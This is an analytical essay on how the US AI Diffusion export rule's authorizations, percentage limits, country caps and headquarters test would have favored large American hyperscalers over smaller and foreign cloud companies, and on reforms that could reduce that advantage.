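A hyperscaler can object to a rule that helps it against its rivals. Suppose that, without the rule, an American hyperscaler would install 100,000 chips in Poland and Polish companies would install 50,000. With the rule, the hyperscaler would install 80,000 and the Polish companies 10,000. The hyperscaler would lose a fifth of its Polish business and have good reason to complain, but its share of the chips would rise from two-thirds to almost 90 percent.

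Smaller cloud companies were much less visible in this argument, so the case that the rule would have hurt them comes mainly from analysts such as Patel and colleagues, and from the rule's provisions.

### Costs that do not shrink with size

Every authorization holder had to prepare an application, follow the security guidelines, file reports and pay an outside assessor each year. Patel and colleagues counted 19 separate certification and policy requirements. Glueck wrote that the process was "not for the faint of heart" and objected to the link with FedRAMP High, the strictest FedRAMP level.

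His complaint is also evidence that large American companies had an advantage. Oracle had already been through FedRAMP High and knew what the assessors would ask for. A regional cloud company in Brazil that had never sold to the US government would have had to start from scratch.

BIS gave no realistic estimate of what all this would cost. To see how size matters, assume that compliance costs each company $3 million a year plus $2 million for every data center, and that an installed H100 costs $40,000:

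| Owner | Yearly compliance cost | Cost per chip | Share of the chips' installed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips at one site | $5 million | $2,500 | 6.3% |
| 8,000 chips at one site | $5 million | $625 | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 chips at 40 sites | $83 million | $83 | 0.2% |

The true figures could be very different, but smaller owners would pay more per chip as long as much of the work must be done once per company or building. A difference of several percent a year could determine whether a company that rents out chips makes a profit.

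The cost per building depends on the size of the site, not the size of the company. A hyperscaler with hundreds of small, older data centers would pay it hundreds of times, and Glueck pointed out that thousands of existing commercial sites did not meet these standards. A new company with one purpose-built hall might have found the standards easier to meet. Glueck also claimed that no data center abroad could comply, because one FedRAMP High control requires a location under US jurisdiction. BIS presumably did not mean to apply that control literally, because then nobody could have used an authorization outside the United States.

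The smallest buyers would have avoided most of these costs, because the exception for about 1,700 H100s a year required only a statement of purchases. The final rule gave each corporate group its own allowance. When Glueck called the exception "almost meaningless" in January, he was describing the draft, which he read as setting one cap for all of a country's suppliers. The heaviest burden would have fallen on companies that needed more chips than the exception allowed but were too small to spread the costs. This group would have grown as chips improved, because the same allowance covers fewer than 500 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, by SemiAnalysis's count.

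Accepting some of this imbalance could help security, because BIS has few officers abroad and could supervise ten large companies more thoroughly than 300 small ones. CNAS, a Washington think tank that supported the rule's security aims, urged the government to fit any revision of the rule to its enforcement capacity (CNAS 2025). Glueck made a similar argument on behalf of his own industry, writing that hyperscalers own and operate their chips and know exactly where they are.

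However, large cloud companies do not necessarily share the government's interests. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* observes that both hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies follow "economic logic, not national security priorities" and will build where electricity is cheap and incentives are generous. This helps explain why BIS offered large companies easy access to foreign markets but limited how much of their computing power they could put there.

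### Limits tied to a company's own fleet

The allowances for universal holders were percentages, so larger companies got larger allowances. A company with 1,000,000 H100s could place 70,000 in Brazil, while one with 20,000 could place 1,400.

Glueck thought the method made no sense as a security measure. If a company adds 100,000 chips in Virginia to run video games, its allowance in Brazil grows by 7,000, although nothing has changed in Brazil. In his view, whether a given number of chips in a country is a problem does not depend on what the company owns elsewhere.

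This objection is strong against the 7 percent limit, which applied country by country, but weaker against the requirement that a US company keep half its computing power at home. BIS wanted most of each company's chips to stay in the United States and allied countries, and a percentage achieves this for a company of any size, while a fixed number of chips would not. But a percentage also makes how much a company can grow abroad depend on how much business it has at home, and the hyperscalers have the most.

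The limits would have affected the hyperscalers very unequally. SemiAnalysis estimated that Oracle was far over them and that Microsoft would come close because of its planned investments in Malaysia, but it expected the major American hyperscalers in general to stay well within the overall limits for several years. These estimates fit the companies' requests, since Oracle wanted the whole rule withdrawn and Microsoft mainly wanted the quantity limits removed.

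Local companies did not face these percentages. A Brazilian company with a national authorization could have kept every chip it owned in Brazil, up to 40,000 H100s in early 2025. An American company with 500,000 chips and a universal authorization could have kept only 35,000 there. A local company with a national authorization could therefore have had more chips in its own country than some hyperscalers had there. But four American companies with 1,000,000 chips each could together have installed 280,000 in Brazil.

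### The headquarters test

Only companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 listed allies could hold a universal authorization. This test depended on nationality, so a small Norwegian cloud company would have passed and a large Indian conglomerate would have failed. It favored the largest cloud companies because the top five are all American.

Some of this advantage was intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in the AI industry, and that American developers might need large clusters of chips abroad to do so. In the subtitle of a RAND paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) asks whether export controls can create a "U.S.-Led Global Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem". A rule with that purpose will favor American companies, but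 it does not have to favor large ones over small ones.

European officials objected mostly to the rule's division of the European Union into tiers. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 member states outside the allied group, among them Austria, Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic countries. Members of the parliament said the tiers threatened the single market, in which companies are supposed to compete on equal terms. Under the rule, a German cloud company with a one-time certification could buy any number of chips for data centers in Berlin, but a Polish competitor could not get the same permission for data centers in either Berlin or Warsaw.

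In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the European Commission opposed restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies" and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Commission also had industrial plans to protect. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported concern that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers warned of harm to "our national AI ecosystems".

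India and Israel also complained about their exclusion, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. Glueck reported that Poland had been on the allied list in the leaked draft but lost its place within two weeks. Microsoft wrote that Polish leaders were asking why their country had been put in the second tier. Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland, so it was also defending its own customers' access.

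These governments and the smaller cloud companies did not necessarily want the same thing. A large Microsoft data center in Warsaw may satisfy a Polish minister worried about the supply of computing power, but not a Polish cloud company that has to compete with it.

The Gulf countries were in a different position because they had needed licenses since 2023. SemiAnalysis described the new rule as far more permissive for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, since their companies could now make small purchases without a license. It also predicted that the largest specialist AI clouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and the Emirati company G42, would be largely unaffected. G42 did get its chips, but through negotiations between governments rather than a national authorization. Its case suggests that money and state support can make up for being headquartered in a restricted country, but few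 regional cloud companies have as much of either.

### One approval for many countries

A universal holder could build in most countries under a single approval, while a national holder needed a new one for each country. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) gives the example of a company in Mumbai that would need two national authorizations to build data centers in Kenya and Israel. An American competitor with universal status could notify BIS of both sites and build them under its existing approval.

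The firm warned that the consequences of falling behind authorized competitors "could be existential" for companies from these countries. It was advertising its help with applications, so it had a reason to make the stakes sound high, but companies that want to expand abroad do face a real disadvantage. The Mumbai company would have had to go through the process twice, and any talks between governments could be slow. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that the Biden administration needed months to help broker Microsoft's deal with G42 and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirates.

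Universal holders might also have faced some of these delays. Hughes Hubbard & Reed read the rule as requiring an arrangement between the US government and the host government before either kind of holder could operate in the host country. On that reading, an American company would also have had to wait for the first agreement with Kenya. After that, it would only have had to notify BIS of its new site, while the Mumbai company would still have had to apply.

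This provision makes little difference to a cloud company that serves only its home country, because that company needs just one authorization. It mainly protects companies that already operate in many countries from companies that want to do the same.

BIS would also have had to give up some oversight to remove this advantage. It could have required a new application from every company in every country, which would have put the hyperscalers and the Mumbai company on equal terms, but it would then have spent much of its time reexamining the same few companies. Or it could have offered every company a single approval, but then it could not have set conditions for particular sites.

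### Country allocations and local demand

In each country outside the allied group, all buyers without an authorization shared a cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Once they reached it, a company that needed more computing power would have had a strong reason to rent it from an authorized owner, in many countries probably an American hyperscaler. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) described such partnerships as a way for countries to get around the cap.

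Patel and colleagues calculated that one cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, an investment of roughly $1 billion, would use up a country's entire shared allocation. Every other buyer there without an authorization could then have bought chips only under the small-purchase exception until the end of 2027. By contrast, each hyperscaler with 1,000,000 H100s could have installed another 70,000 in the same country.

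BIS expected many customers to use AI without owning the chips. It wrote that even with controls on where chips and model weights could be located, people everywhere could still reach the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces, on which the rule placed no new restrictions. That access may be enough for a hospital or a bank, but it does not help a local company that wants to sell computing power.

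BIS set the same allocation for every country, so it would have mattered much more to some than to others. An allocation of 50,000 H100s, which would cost about $2 billion, comes to one chip for every 28 people in Estonia (population 1.4 million) and one for every 28,000 in India (about 1.4 billion). The Baltic ministers had a better argument about status and the single market than about the number of chips. India had more reason to complain about quantity, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought it would reach the cap quickly.

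The hyperscalers did not expect to win all of this displaced demand. Microsoft reported that customers in these countries doubted whether it could supply them in future, because its own growth there was also limited. Both Microsoft and Oracle warned that such customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Patel and colleagues called the argument that Huawei would gain influence this way "incorrect". The rule never operated, so neither prediction was tested.

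A national authorization was the main way for local companies to avoid the limit set by their country's allocation, because chips obtained under it did not count toward that limit. If BIS approved several local owners in a country, the pressure to use foreign clouds there could have been fairly weak. Local companies would not have had access to this authorization if their government had no arrangement with Washington.

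### What the 2024 and 2026 rules suggest

The original Data Center VEU is a useful comparison because it had no headquarters test, fleet percentages or country allocations. Large and well-connected companies could still more easily handle the costs of applying and complying, the dependence on the host government, and BIS's freedom to set private conditions for each company.

Almost any program that licenses owners will have these effects, because the agency running it must ask owners for information and decide whom to trust. The other advantages came from choices BIS made in January 2025.

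The July 2026 list for the Emirates shows that BIS could favor large companies without licensing owners under detailed public standards. The list exempted eight American companies by name, including all five of the largest owners of AI computing power. It left out CoreWeave and every smaller American cloud company. Companies did not have to prepare a long application or buy an annual attestation, so fixed costs cannot explain which ones got on the list.

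In the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, the exemption for US-headquartered buyers favors American companies over all others, and the smallest American cloud company qualifies on the same terms as Amazon. A Singaporean company that buys 2,000 H100s for its home market needs a license, while an American company that buys 20,000 for the same market does not. Most of the exempted chips will still go to the hyperscalers because they buy the most.

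### Changes that would reduce the advantage

The 7 percent limit is the easiest provision to give up. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed removing it because the security standards and the 25 percent limit already served most of its purpose. Without it, the company with 20,000 chips could place 5,000 in Brazil instead of 1,400, enough for a useful data center. But the company with 1,000,000 chips could place 250,000 there instead of 70,000, so the gap between the two companies would grow from 68,600 chips to 245,000.

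An absolute limit would avoid that. If every holder could install up to 40,000 H100s in a country, whatever it owned elsewhere, the smaller company could build as much there as the larger one. But BIS would lose control of the total. Ten holders could install 400,000 chips in one country, and no rule would require an American company to keep half of its computing power in the United States. BIS could instead keep the percentages and add a minimum allowance, for instance 5,000 chips per country for any approved company. That would help small companies while adding few chips overall.

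Later drafts have included absolute thresholds. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, one Commerce Department proposal would have required pre-authorization for anything above 1,000 GB300s before BIS could issue export licenses. Such a threshold is the same for all buyers, but the largest can still spread the cost of obtaining permission over far more chips.

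Shared audits would reduce those costs. Many smaller owners lease space in buildings that also house their competitors. An assessor could examine the building once, and every tenant could rely on the result. Under the cost assumptions used earlier, five tenants sharing the $2 million site cost would each pay $400,000, cutting the 2,000-chip owner's annual bill from $5 million to $3.4 million. The January 2025 rule went partway by accepting signed assurances from the building's owner. However, a shared audit would not cover each tenant's staff, passwords or customers, and a careless assessor could leave every tenant exposed.

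Simpler country tiers would mainly help companies that the headquarters test had shut out. CNAS reported that the rule's complexity had substantially concerned America's partners. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested moving the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland into the allied group, raising India's allocation and telling other countries they could earn a better status. A Polish cloud company could then have bought 20,000 chips for Warsaw on the same terms as a German one in Berlin. BIS would have received a one-time certification from the Polish company instead of customer lists and reports every six months.

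The same two analysts also recommended a change that would have made it harder for small buyers to get chips. They wanted to cut the license-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 300 and then double it each year for three years. They argued that a smuggler could set up several shell companies and collect 1,700 chips through each. With the lower allowance, a smuggler who wanted 5,100 chips in the first year would need 17 shell companies instead of three. But an honest start-up that wanted 1,000 chips that year would need a license.
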